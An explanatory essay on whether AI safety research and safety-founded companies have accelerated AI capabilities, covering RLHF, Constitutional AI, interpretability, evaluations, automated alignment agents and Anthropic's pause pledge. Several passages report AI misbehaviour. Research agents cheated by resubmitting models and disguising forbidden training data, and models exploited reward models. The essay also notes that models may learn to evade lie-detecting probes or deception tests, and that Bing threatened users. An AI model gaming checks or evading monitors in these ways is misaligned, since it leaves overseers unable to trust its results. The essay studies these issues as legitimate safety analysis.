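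Microsoft's Bing chatbot began insulting and threatening users soon after its release in February 2023. Habryka, relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, thought this showed that training by imitation alone could not produce a sellable product. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as much as Bing did. One participant suggested that RLHF matters more for avoiding terrible answers than for producing good ones. If so, comparisons of typical answers would understate RLHF's commercial value, because a company decides whether to release a chatbot largely by how bad its worst answers are.

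The two men also disagreed about whether others would have developed RLHF. Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety himself, and that the only other company he could think of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. DeepMind had also trained a chatbot, Sparrow, on human feedback by September 2022, but one of its senior researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had led the first RLHF project on language models at OpenAI. Companies with no connection to the original group had therefore shown little interest by the time of ChatGPT, which suggests a delay of at least some months if the group had never existed.

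Christiano's argument from small numbers is his weakest. It is a sensible starting assumption for an average safety project, but people discuss RLHF because it was far from average. He accepted that the details of a case could overturn the assumption.

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, when the yearly total was between $200 billion and $500 billion. Christiano could accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. They then estimated how much later powerful AI would have arrived if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT:

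| | Delay without ChatGPT | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks | A small rise in investment buys a small amount of time |
| Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks | The new money went more directly into building powerful AI, and ChatGPT may have started a race between Google and Microsoft |

These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka gave RLHF credit for at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would come to at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well without RLHF, so his figure for RLHF alone would be close to zero. In a footnote he guessed that his own work at OpenAI, including early training of language models, had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

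Direct comparisons of models' answers show that RLHF made models more usable. The estimates, in weeks, of how much it sped up the industry have no comparable support, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without ChatGPT. Whether RLHF reduced the total risk could depend on whether it shortened the time to prepare by a few days or by two months.

### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture, a London AI safety company, published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) three weeks after Christiano's essay. The company objected to his reasoning more than to RLHF itself.

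Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked on the most advanced models, and they faced little commercial pressure. This weakens the claim that others would have developed training on human feedback (RLHF) anyway, because markets find good ideas quickly only when many informed people are looking for them. Conjecture warned safety researchers not to assume that what seems obvious to them is obvious to everyone, and the slow spread of RLHF before ChatGPT supports that warning. This reply to the claim would be much weaker today, when several rich companies compete to improve their models.

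Conjecture also argued that small advances have large effects later because progress compounds. In the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, its defender imagined a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20 per cent a year. If the industry started at $100 billion and grew at the same rate, the extra $2 billion would become $12 billion after ten years. But the whole industry would also have grown sixfold, so it would still be only 40 days ahead of where it would have been without the discovery, the same lead as in the first year.

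A critic in the same discussion argued more generally that if progress is exponential, a discovery saves only the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance, and compounding adds nothing. The critic noticed that the "small" advance in Conjecture's graph equaled a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. Conjecture's defender answered that the graph was only an illustration and that people underestimate such effects when they look at the short term. The time saved would grow if a discovery also raised the industry's rate of growth, for example by drawing new companies into a race. Habryka believed that ChatGPT had done this, so his argument supports Conjecture's conclusion better than the graph does.

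Conjecture added, correctly, that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration, the accelerations would add up. That is a good reason to judge the field's work as a whole, but Christiano had already done so when he said that safety research as a whole accounted for a small part of total capabilities progress.

Christiano thought that avoiding RLHF would enlarge what researchers call an overhang, the gap between what existing models could do and what people have so far got them to do. People would underestimate AI for longer and invest less, then discover their mistake and rush to catch up with more powerful systems, so most of the time gained would be lost. He also expected the most useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones.

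Conjecture replied that closing an overhang is the same thing as advancing capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique a few years before it became widely known. Companies then trained their models to reason this way. Conjecture believed the delay had slowed progress drastically, though it offered no measurement. It also warned that nobody can tell in advance which newly discovered ability will make a model dangerous.

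Closing an overhang early is a good idea if somebody is about to close it anyway and doing so doesn't attract more money. ChatGPT attracted more money, which supports Conjecture's argument. It also made politicians and the public pay attention, and within about seven months came the extinction statement and the taskforce that became Britain's AI Security Institute. Christiano counted this kind of attention as a possible benefit, though its value depends on what governments did with those months.

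Conjecture also wanted a much higher standard of proof for any argument in favour of advancing capabilities. Investors, journals and colleagues all reward such work, so people will keep finding plausible reasons to do it. A single group can also go ahead without anyone else's consent, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone. The critic in the discussion, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, had felt the opposite pressure there, including discomfort at the thought of contributing to a disaster and disapproval from others in the field. Both accounts can be right, because researchers may sincerely dislike advancing capabilities while their company keeps the projects that happen to do so. Conjecture's warning is therefore strong for companies choosing between projects. Its demand for "overwhelmingly convincing" arguments goes too far, because it would rule out work that did a lot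 for safety but might speed up capabilities slightly.

### Letting a model give the feedback

Human feedback is slow and expensive to collect. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic replaced part of it with feedback from a model. The researchers gave a helpful model harmful requests, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi. They asked it to criticise each of its answers according to a written principle and rewrite it, then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and the researchers used its choices instead of people's judgements about harm to train a reward model. People supplied only about ten principles and the judgements of which answers were helpful.

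Bai and colleagues wanted to prepare for AI systems that people can't supervise unaided, and to let outsiders read a model's rules instead of guessing at them from thousands of private judgements. They also wanted to stop models from dodging difficult questions, which Anthropic's earlier models had learned to do because contractors rewarded evasive answers. People who compared the models judged the new ones less harmful than the earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness, but Anthropic had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favoured the new method.

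A chatbot that explains its refusals and otherwise answers the question is also easier to sell than one that dodges questions. Constitutional AI let Anthropic change a model's behaviour without paying for a new set of judgements, and Bai and colleagues listed the time this saved among their reasons for using it. The method therefore has the same double effect as RLHF. There is no estimate of how much time it saved the industry.

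### Rewarding each step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a reward model does better if it learns from each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Contractors for OpenAI marked 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematical problems as right, wrong or unclear. The reward model learned to estimate the chance that each step was correct, and multiplied these chances to score the whole solution. If it gives each of ten steps a 95 per cent chance, the solution scores 0.60. If it gives one of those steps only a 20 per cent chance, the score falls to 0.13.

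The researchers then had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and used the reward model to choose one. The chosen solution was correct for 78 per cent of 500 competition problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it was correct for 73 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for a reward model trained only on final answers. The training data for these two models differed, but the step-by-step method also did better in a smaller experiment in which both kinds of model were trained on the same solutions.

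Lightman and colleagues concluded that the method had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer way to train also performed better, and they hoped this would lead companies to adopt it. However, they measured only performance. They called the method safer because it rewards reasoning that people approve of, whereas a model rewarded for final answers may learn to get them by any means. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues gives this argument some support, since it found that feedback on steps made models less likely to reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* used the reward model only to choose between solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, and Lightman and colleagues did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

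### What the reasoning models took from it

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model that reasons at length before it answers. Lightman, Kosaraju and Karl Cobbe, who all co-wrote the step-by-step study, worked on it. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but it has not published enough detail to show whether it rewarded individual reasoning steps.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published far more about the rival model it released four months later. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started with a model that had learned only to predict text, and had it write 16 answers to each problem. A simple program checked the final answers, and training made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. If four of the 16 are right, for example, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about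 −0.6. This training used no human judgements, and it raised the model's success rate on a well-known mathematics competition from 16 to 78 per cent.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because the language model learned to exploit them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek had tried rewarding individual steps and given up because, outside simple cases, it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct. The negative alignment tax therefore did not hold when DeepSeek tried the method on a large scale. DeepSeek chose rewards for final answers, the approach that Lightman and colleagues had considered less safe, because it worked better. It also found an ordinary, positive alignment tax, since performance fell slightly when it rewarded the model for reasoning in one language so that people could follow it.

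DeepSeek returned to training on preferences at the end, to make the model pleasant and harmless as well as good at mathematics. Another DeepSeek model judged how helpful the answers were, much as in Constitutional AI. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer made the model more likely to exploit them.

RLHF therefore contributed mostly indirectly to training models on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's safety researchers had to build the systems for applying reinforcement learning to large language models, and DeepSeek used a simplified version of the algorithm that trained InstructGPT, keeping the penalty for straying too far from an earlier version of the model. But researchers had long used reinforcement learning to master games with a clear winner, and applying it to problems with a checkable answer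 was a natural next step. RLHF may have made that step happen sooner, though nobody has estimated by how much.

Reinforcement learning now takes a much larger share of training than it did for InstructGPT. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning used 17 per cent of the computing in its authors' project, about 1.4 million hours on specialised chips, and predicts that the share will grow. The leading companies keep most of their training budgets secret, so their share could be quite different.

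The best share also seems to depend on the model. In experiments for *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a tiny 20-million-parameter model did best when reinforcement learning took 5 per cent of a small computing budget, but 32 per cent of a larger one. Larger models sometimes gained more from further training on text, at least when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

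Much of today's reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, and would work without human feedback. A critic who blames RLHF for reasoning models would have to show that companies learned to train them sooner because safety researchers had first used human feedback to train chatbots.

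## Have interpretability, evaluations and automated alignment research made models stronger?

Interpretability has helped researchers design at least one family of language models, and one company now sells it as a way to train better ones. Nobody has shown how much sooner, if at all, the most advanced models arrived because of it. Most of the speed-up claimed for evaluations and automated safety research is plausible but unproven.

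### The "Hungry Hungry Hippos" design

Critics of interpretability most often cite *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that understanding models helps engineers build better ones. The researchers wanted an alternative to the transformer, the design behind nearly all well-known language models, that needed less computing. A transformer relies on attention, which compares every word in a text with the others, so doubling the length of the text requires about four times as much computing. State space models instead carry forward a running summary of the text, so doubling its length only a little more than doubles the computing, but they were much worse at language.

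To find out why, Fu and colleagues drew on interpretability research that Anthropic had published earlier that year on induction heads, parts of a transformer that copy patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head looks back to the first "Mrs" and predicts "Dalloway". Anthropic's researchers argued that this kind of copying explains most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

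Fu and colleagues credited this work and used it to choose two tests. In one, a model had to recall which symbol had followed a marker earlier in a sequence. In the other, it saw several pairs of letters and numbers and had to recall the number paired with one letter. Older state space models did badly, so they designed a new component, H3, that could remember earlier symbols and compare them. The table gives the test results for tiny models and the perplexity of larger ones. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words.

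| Design | Marker test | Pairs test | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | Not reported | Not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | Not reported | Not reported | 19.6 |

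On its own, H3 nearly matched the transformer, a large improvement. But the models that beat the transformer were hybrids that kept some attention, and hybrids built on the older design did almost as well. The component most influenced by interpretability lowered the H3 hybrid's perplexity by only 0.2.

The largest hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters, about a 65th of GPT-3's size. A smaller one generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of the same size. That speed came from the general state space approach, not from anything Anthropic discovered. Fu and colleagues might have found the weakness without Anthropic's help, because the test with pairs came from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others.

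In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online discussion of H3, one participant said they knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had reached state-of-the-art models. In December 2023 Tri Dao, a co-author of the H3 paper, and Albert Gu published Mamba, a state space design that reuses part of H3. NVIDIA and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba with attention, which makes the participant's observation less reassuring, though neither company makes the most capable models.

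It is documented that interpretability research inspired a new design, and plausible that later designs based on it made some models cheaper to run. The claim that this research brought dangerous systems closer is speculative, partly because the leading companies keep their designs secret.

### Has interpretability been harmless only because it was weak?

In 2023 Nicholas Kross warned that if safety-minded people kept going into interpretability, a catastrophe would become more likely. He thought the work was dangerous if it helped people understand a model's reasoning without giving them a reliable way to change it, because developers would use that understanding to make their models more capable. He conceded that in practice people often ignored interpretability or found little use for it. His argument also overlooks that a developer who saw her model planning to deceive its users could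 decide not to release it, even if she had no idea how to fix it.

Others in the field claim that interpretability has barely advanced AI capabilities. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn, who soon afterwards co-founded Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan knew of only two exceptions, the H3 architecture and a successor. They thought most advances had come from trial and error and broad insights, not from a detailed understanding of how models work internally.

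However, they suspected that the tools had done little for capabilities because the tools were not yet good enough to do much for anyone. A contributor to the discussion wanted to understand AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, well enough to rewrite it by hand. He thought that safety would require that level of understanding, and that such understanding would also make models much more powerful. If he is right, the record so far is weak evidence about the effects of better tools.

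One participant in the H3 discussion went further and judged the whole field harmful, because making models stronger is easier than making them safe and far more people are working on it. Another pointed out that this doesn't follow, since one more way to make models stronger may add little if many already exist, while a single workable way to make them safe could be extremely valuable. The first participant wanted researchers to concentrate on models' values, so that any use for their findings would be in safety. But broader research is more likely to uncover problems that nobody knew to look for.

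Defenders of interpretability sometimes provide evidence for critics who say it makes models stronger. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, argues that interpretability is useful and credits the study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". One of its examples is research on attention sinks, words that receive a model's surplus attention. OpenAI's widely used gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, can attend to nothing instead, and OpenAI's documentation compares this feature with the research on attention sinks. But the researchers who named attention sinks wanted models to handle long texts efficiently, so this is not an example of safety research making models stronger.

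### Selling interpretability as a way to train models

The company Goodfire is a clearer test of the critics' worry, because it develops interpretability tools partly for safety and sells them to people who build models. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire invites a few partners to work with it on "custom, interpretable, frontier models".

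Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* explains the plan with the example of a model trained on mathematical answers written in pirate slang. Ordinary training teaches the model both the mathematics and the slang. Goodfire splits each change that training would make into labelled parts, such as arithmetic, pirate talk and an encouraging tone, and tries to keep only the useful ones. Deleting the pirate part fails because the model still learns the slang another way, but the company says other methods work.

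The same control might stop a model from learning to deceive people. Goodfire also expects "a dramatically better return to scale", which would mean a stronger model for the same amount of computing. That would be a large capability externality, but so far it is only the company's forecast.

*Features as Rewards* (2026), a paper from Goodfire, reports a more concrete result on hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. The researchers first had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro grade examples of a model's behaviour, which was slow and expensive. They then trained probes, small programs that read the model's internal activity, to predict those grades. One probe detected likely hallucinations, and others scored the model's attempts to retract or correct them. Those scores served as rewards for reinforcement learning, which Goodfire says halved the model's hallucinations.

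A model that makes up fewer facts is easier to sell, but using probes as rewards could have a larger effect by letting developers train AI on many more kinds of work. DeepSeek relied mainly on rewards for answers that a program could check. If probes keep working in larger models, they could provide rewards for open-ended tasks that no program can check, using little compute. This broader use is plausible, but Goodfire's published results on hallucinations don't establish it.

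Critics in another online discussion, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, argued that an interpretability tool may eventually stop working if developers use it to train a model. For example, a model that loses reward whenever a probe detects a lie may learn to lie in ways the probe misses. Developers would then have a more useful model but a less reliable way to check it.

Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail like this. In its hallucination work, it ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model that training could not alter, and it says the probes could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. It also suggests using lightweight tools for training and different, more thorough ones for testing. It calls this hypothetical and says the two sets of tools may share assumptions, in which case a model could evade both in the same way.

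Goodfire denies that it is trying to create superintelligence by having AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. But its intentions matter less if customers can use its tools however they like.

### Should researchers publish?

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post partly because people were worried about H3. They accepted that publishing brings in new researchers, exposes mistakes and makes the subject respectable in universities. But most readers of a popular machine-learning paper care more about building better models than about safety, and nobody can take a publication back.

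Hobbhahn and Chan recommended that researchers compare how much a finding would help safety with how much it would help people build stronger models. Under their proposal, a researcher would show a risky finding only to a few people she trusted. She could post a less risky one on a forum whose readers mostly cared about safety, and submit a harmless one to a conference. They thought basic insights into how models work were the riskiest, and were less worried about further examples of a known mechanism or detection techniques such as probes. They also warned that a few findings probably have most of the effect, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm shouldn't assume that a major one will be safe.

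Three years later, Goodfire was using probes as a source of training rewards. This shows how hard it is to apply the criteria in advance, though it doesn't prove that probes are dangerous. One contributor to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* had predicted that people would often learn an insight's uses only years after its publication.

Some contributors wanted much more secrecy. Nate Soares would have liked a large community that shared its findings internally, kept them from the rest of the world and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. Another contributor admired Anthropic's research on transformers but thought publishing it had probably done harm, because it inspired attempts at better designs.

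Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought that barriers to sharing would damage a young field, and that beginners worried far too much about their first projects. Another argument against secrecy was that interpretability tools improve when thousands of people use them and fix small faults. A commenter quoted someone who would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their models. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much each month of preparation reduces extinction risk. If each month reduces it by 0.2 percentage points, the tools would have to reduce it by more than 1.2 points.

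The contributors also disagreed about incentives. One guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team felt pressure to produce work that excited its colleagues, and that results that improved models excited them most. Another thought the team chose its own research, and that the company influenced it mainly by selecting whom to hire. Neither offered evidence from inside Anthropic.

Interpretability researchers have largely chosen to publish their work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish much of their interpretability research, and Goodfire lists at least eight papers from February to May 2026, including one on tracing a model's unwanted behaviour to its training data. Companies may still withhold their most valuable findings, whether for safety or for profit, and outsiders would not know.

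### When a warning becomes a target

Evaluations of dangerous abilities can become targets because they turn a vague ability into a score, and developers are very good at raising scores. Goodfire describes the basic recipe for success in machine learning as "find a metric that correlates with what you care about and climb toward it".

Suppose an evaluator publishes 100 hacking tasks to warn governments when AI becomes good at breaking into computers. A developer that wants to sell a security product can use the same tasks to test which of two training methods makes a model better at hacking. If its model scores very well, the developer can advertise the score.

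The best-known dispute of this kind involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. It measures a general ability, not a specific danger, but Epoch created it to help the world follow AI's progress. Leading models at first solved less than 2 per cent of the problems. In December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

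Epoch later explained that its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's involvement until around the time o3 was announced. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch kept back a separate set for checking and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved about 10 per cent of the problems in Epoch's own test. The lower score does not prove cheating, because that version differed from the one OpenAI had tested and OpenAI may have given its model more computing time.

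OpenAI's secret funding and its use of the score as publicity are well documented. The problems could plausibly have helped OpenAI compare models during development, since a developer can learn from a test without training on its answers. The suspicion that OpenAI broke its promise is speculative.

Defenders of evaluations usually argue that nobody can act on a danger that was never measured. A developer could treat the AI Security Institute's tests of self-copying skills as a target, but without them ministers would have had only experts' opinions. Large developers can write their own tests, so an outside evaluation probably adds little to what they could do, but most governments would find such an evaluation much harder to replace.

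Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping their questions secret and giving developers only an overall score. This also helps keep the tests useful as warnings of dangerous behavior. Hobbhahn and Chan feared that developers would train models to pass tests for deception, and that the models would still deceive people in ways the tests didn't cover.

### AI agents that do safety research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) deliberately used safety benchmarks as targets in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct ten known faults in language models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, seeking power and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. Anthropic supported the study and published it in August.

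For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they learned before trying again. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks.

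The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The overall result was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which rewards balanced progress. For example, shares of 80, 50 and 10 per cent have a geometric mean of 34 per cent, and a method scores zero overall if it fails to improve the result on just one benchmark.

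For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted when another AI system probed the models in conversation. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because each person could submit an idea only once, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. Starting the agents from the human ideas did not help. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

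In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised that version's safety score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples, but the early version had already received some safety training, and the score covered only the ten faults.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, though in some they disguised forbidden training data. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that the results may not extend to problems without a good benchmark.

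Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but a method that raised those scores would have passed. Their study therefore doesn't show that the methods met Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter rule, which would require capabilities to stay unchanged. The Safetywashing study found that some safety scores rise with general ability, so part of a gain in safety could come from greater capability.

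The agents are the larger concern. Someone could replace the deception benchmarks with programming tests and have the same agents search for ways to make a model better at programming. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so other developers could try this. The agents have been shown to reduce known faults, and they could plausibly speed up AI development in general. But AI companies already use agents in their own research, so this system may add little.

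Capabilities research may also benefit more from automation, because it is easier to score. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will improve more slowly than capabilities once the remaining faults appear only during days of independent work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a worse possibility, in which a developer releases a dangerous system believing it is safe. This could happen because much safety research depends on judgements that people find hard to check, so even honest agents could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice.

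As a made-up example, suppose safety research takes 12 months of work that benchmarks can score and 12 months of work that only people can judge. Building a dangerous system takes 24 months of work, and benchmarks can score all of it. Without AI agents, both take 24 months. If agents do the scorable work ten times as fast, the dangerous system is ready after 2.4 months and the safety research after 13.2 months.

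Developers could prevent this gap by putting the agents to work on safety first and delaying the dangerous system by about 11 months. Otherwise, researchers would need reliable ways to score the rest of the safety work. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which faults the next generation of AI will have, and building a system that turns a few examples of a new fault into a test. Both ideas would mainly help safety. They also want a model that predicts, before anyone runs an experiment, whether it will succeed, which could save capabilities researchers as much time as it saves safety researchers.

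## Have companies founded for safety sped up the race?

People who feared advanced AI helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies now leading the race to build it. Critics think these companies have sped up AI far more than any single safety technique has. The critics are probably right about OpenAI. Anthropic is harder to judge, because its rivals were already racing when it began to sell a model.

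### How fear of AI helped to start three companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The next year, Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Legg and Hassabis met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thiel was one of the institute's largest donors. Jaan Tallinn also invested in DeepMind. Google bought the company in 2014.

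OpenAI began partly as an answer to Google. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research. That May, Sam Altman wrote to him that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, Altman thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later in a lawsuit between them. Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI in December 2015. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised it $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money.

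Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round, worth $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who also funded AI safety and later went to prison for fraud, led a $580 million round.

In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most human work.) He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling one of his fiercest critics, so "than anyone else" deserves little weight, but the history of DeepMind's funding supports part of what he said. Donors worried about AI gave a tiny amount compared with what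 Google, Microsoft and Amazon later spent, but their money mattered because few other investors took human-level AI seriously in 2010.

The worried founders also made discoveries that helped the whole industry. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), ten researchers at or working with OpenAI showed how a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as the model grows. With enough data and computing, the relation is roughly:

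loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

Under the formula, a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 16 per cent lower. The formula can't predict which new abilities a larger model will have, but it gave companies a reason to expect a return on a larger model before they paid for it. Four of the ten researchers, including Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

Google's behaviour is the best evidence that OpenAI changed the pace. By 2021 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it kept from the general public, partly because it worried about false and offensive answers. It rushed out a competitor within four months of ChatGPT's release. Christiano and Habryka's estimates of between one and 16 weeks were for ChatGPT alone. OpenAI's total effect is probably larger, because it also includes GPT-3 and the scaling results.

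### What Anthropic said about the frontier

In AI, "the frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Whether Anthropic promised not to push it forward depends on whether one goes by its published texts or by what people remember of private conversations.

Anthropic's main early text is *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023. In it, the company said it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It argued that safety researchers needed large models, since some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods worked only on large models. It also wanted to avoid "a scenario in which safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". Anthropic had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun to release it only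 once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

Some well-informed people believed Anthropic had promised never to release the leading model, though none of these statements is such a promise. Moskovitz, who had invested in the company, thought it had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The essayist Gwern Branwen spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and came away with the impression that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only second-best ones to the public until somebody else had moved ahead. When a critic later raised this with Anthropic employees, some replied that it might have been a priority at the time but was never an explicit commitment.

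According to TechCrunch, however, by April 2023 Anthropic was telling investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. It also predicted in its fundraising documents that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat its competitors on most of the usual tests. It has released many leading models since.

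Anthropic went from holding a model back to competing for first place without announcing a change of policy. Nobody has produced a written promise that it broke. But an investor and an outside writer separately formed the same mistaken belief, and the company benefited from a reputation for restraint while raising money and hiring.

Anthropic made a real sacrifice by not releasing Claude in 2022, since it could have had a popular chatbot before OpenAI did. The decision delayed the arrival of such a chatbot by a few months at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Defenders can cite this as proof that restraint by one company achieves little. Critics can reply that OpenAI was also founded in the name of safety.

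### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of danger and the safeguards the company would need at each one. Anthropic said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. This commitment was much firmer than anything in *Core Views* and did not depend on what rivals were doing.

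Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and report regularly on risk. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while others raced ahead.

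Kaplan's argument is reasonable if the competitors are less careful, because a pause would let them take the lead. But the argument also means the pledge has little force when the race is close, which is when competitors pressure one another most. Amodei has written that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If every company waits until it has a clear lead, at most one will ever be in a position to pause.

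### Is it harmful to do safety research there?

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argued that people worried about AI should not take jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, even in safety. Ellen is an organiser of AI Safety Camp, a training programme for researchers. He thinks safety staff cannot catch up, because their colleagues keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. He also argues that methods for inspecting and steering a model help the company turn it into a product, and that research on a dangerous ability can inspire someone to build it. Managers can also move safety researchers to other work, and the researchers must then accept it or leave.

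Ellen's last argument is that a visible safety team improves a company's reputation, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. The company would benefit in this way even if the team's research were excellent and had no effect on capabilities, so testing the team's research methods would not detect this benefit.

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and lists vacancies, disagreed in the comments on the essay. It thought the best step for some of its readers was to work at a leading AI company, even in a role outside safety. It gave several reasons in its published guidance: a leading but careful project could do enormous good, staff gain skills and connections, and some work that makes models more useful probably doesn't make them more dangerous. It also urged people to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation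 that might do great harm.

Ellen answered that many people would go from a job listing to the application form without reading the guidance. 80,000 Hours had already taken down one engineering vacancy after he complained, but it still listed others that he thought helped the companies grow. He suggested putting a link to the warnings in each listing, which would take little effort and make sense even if 80,000 Hours was right about the jobs.

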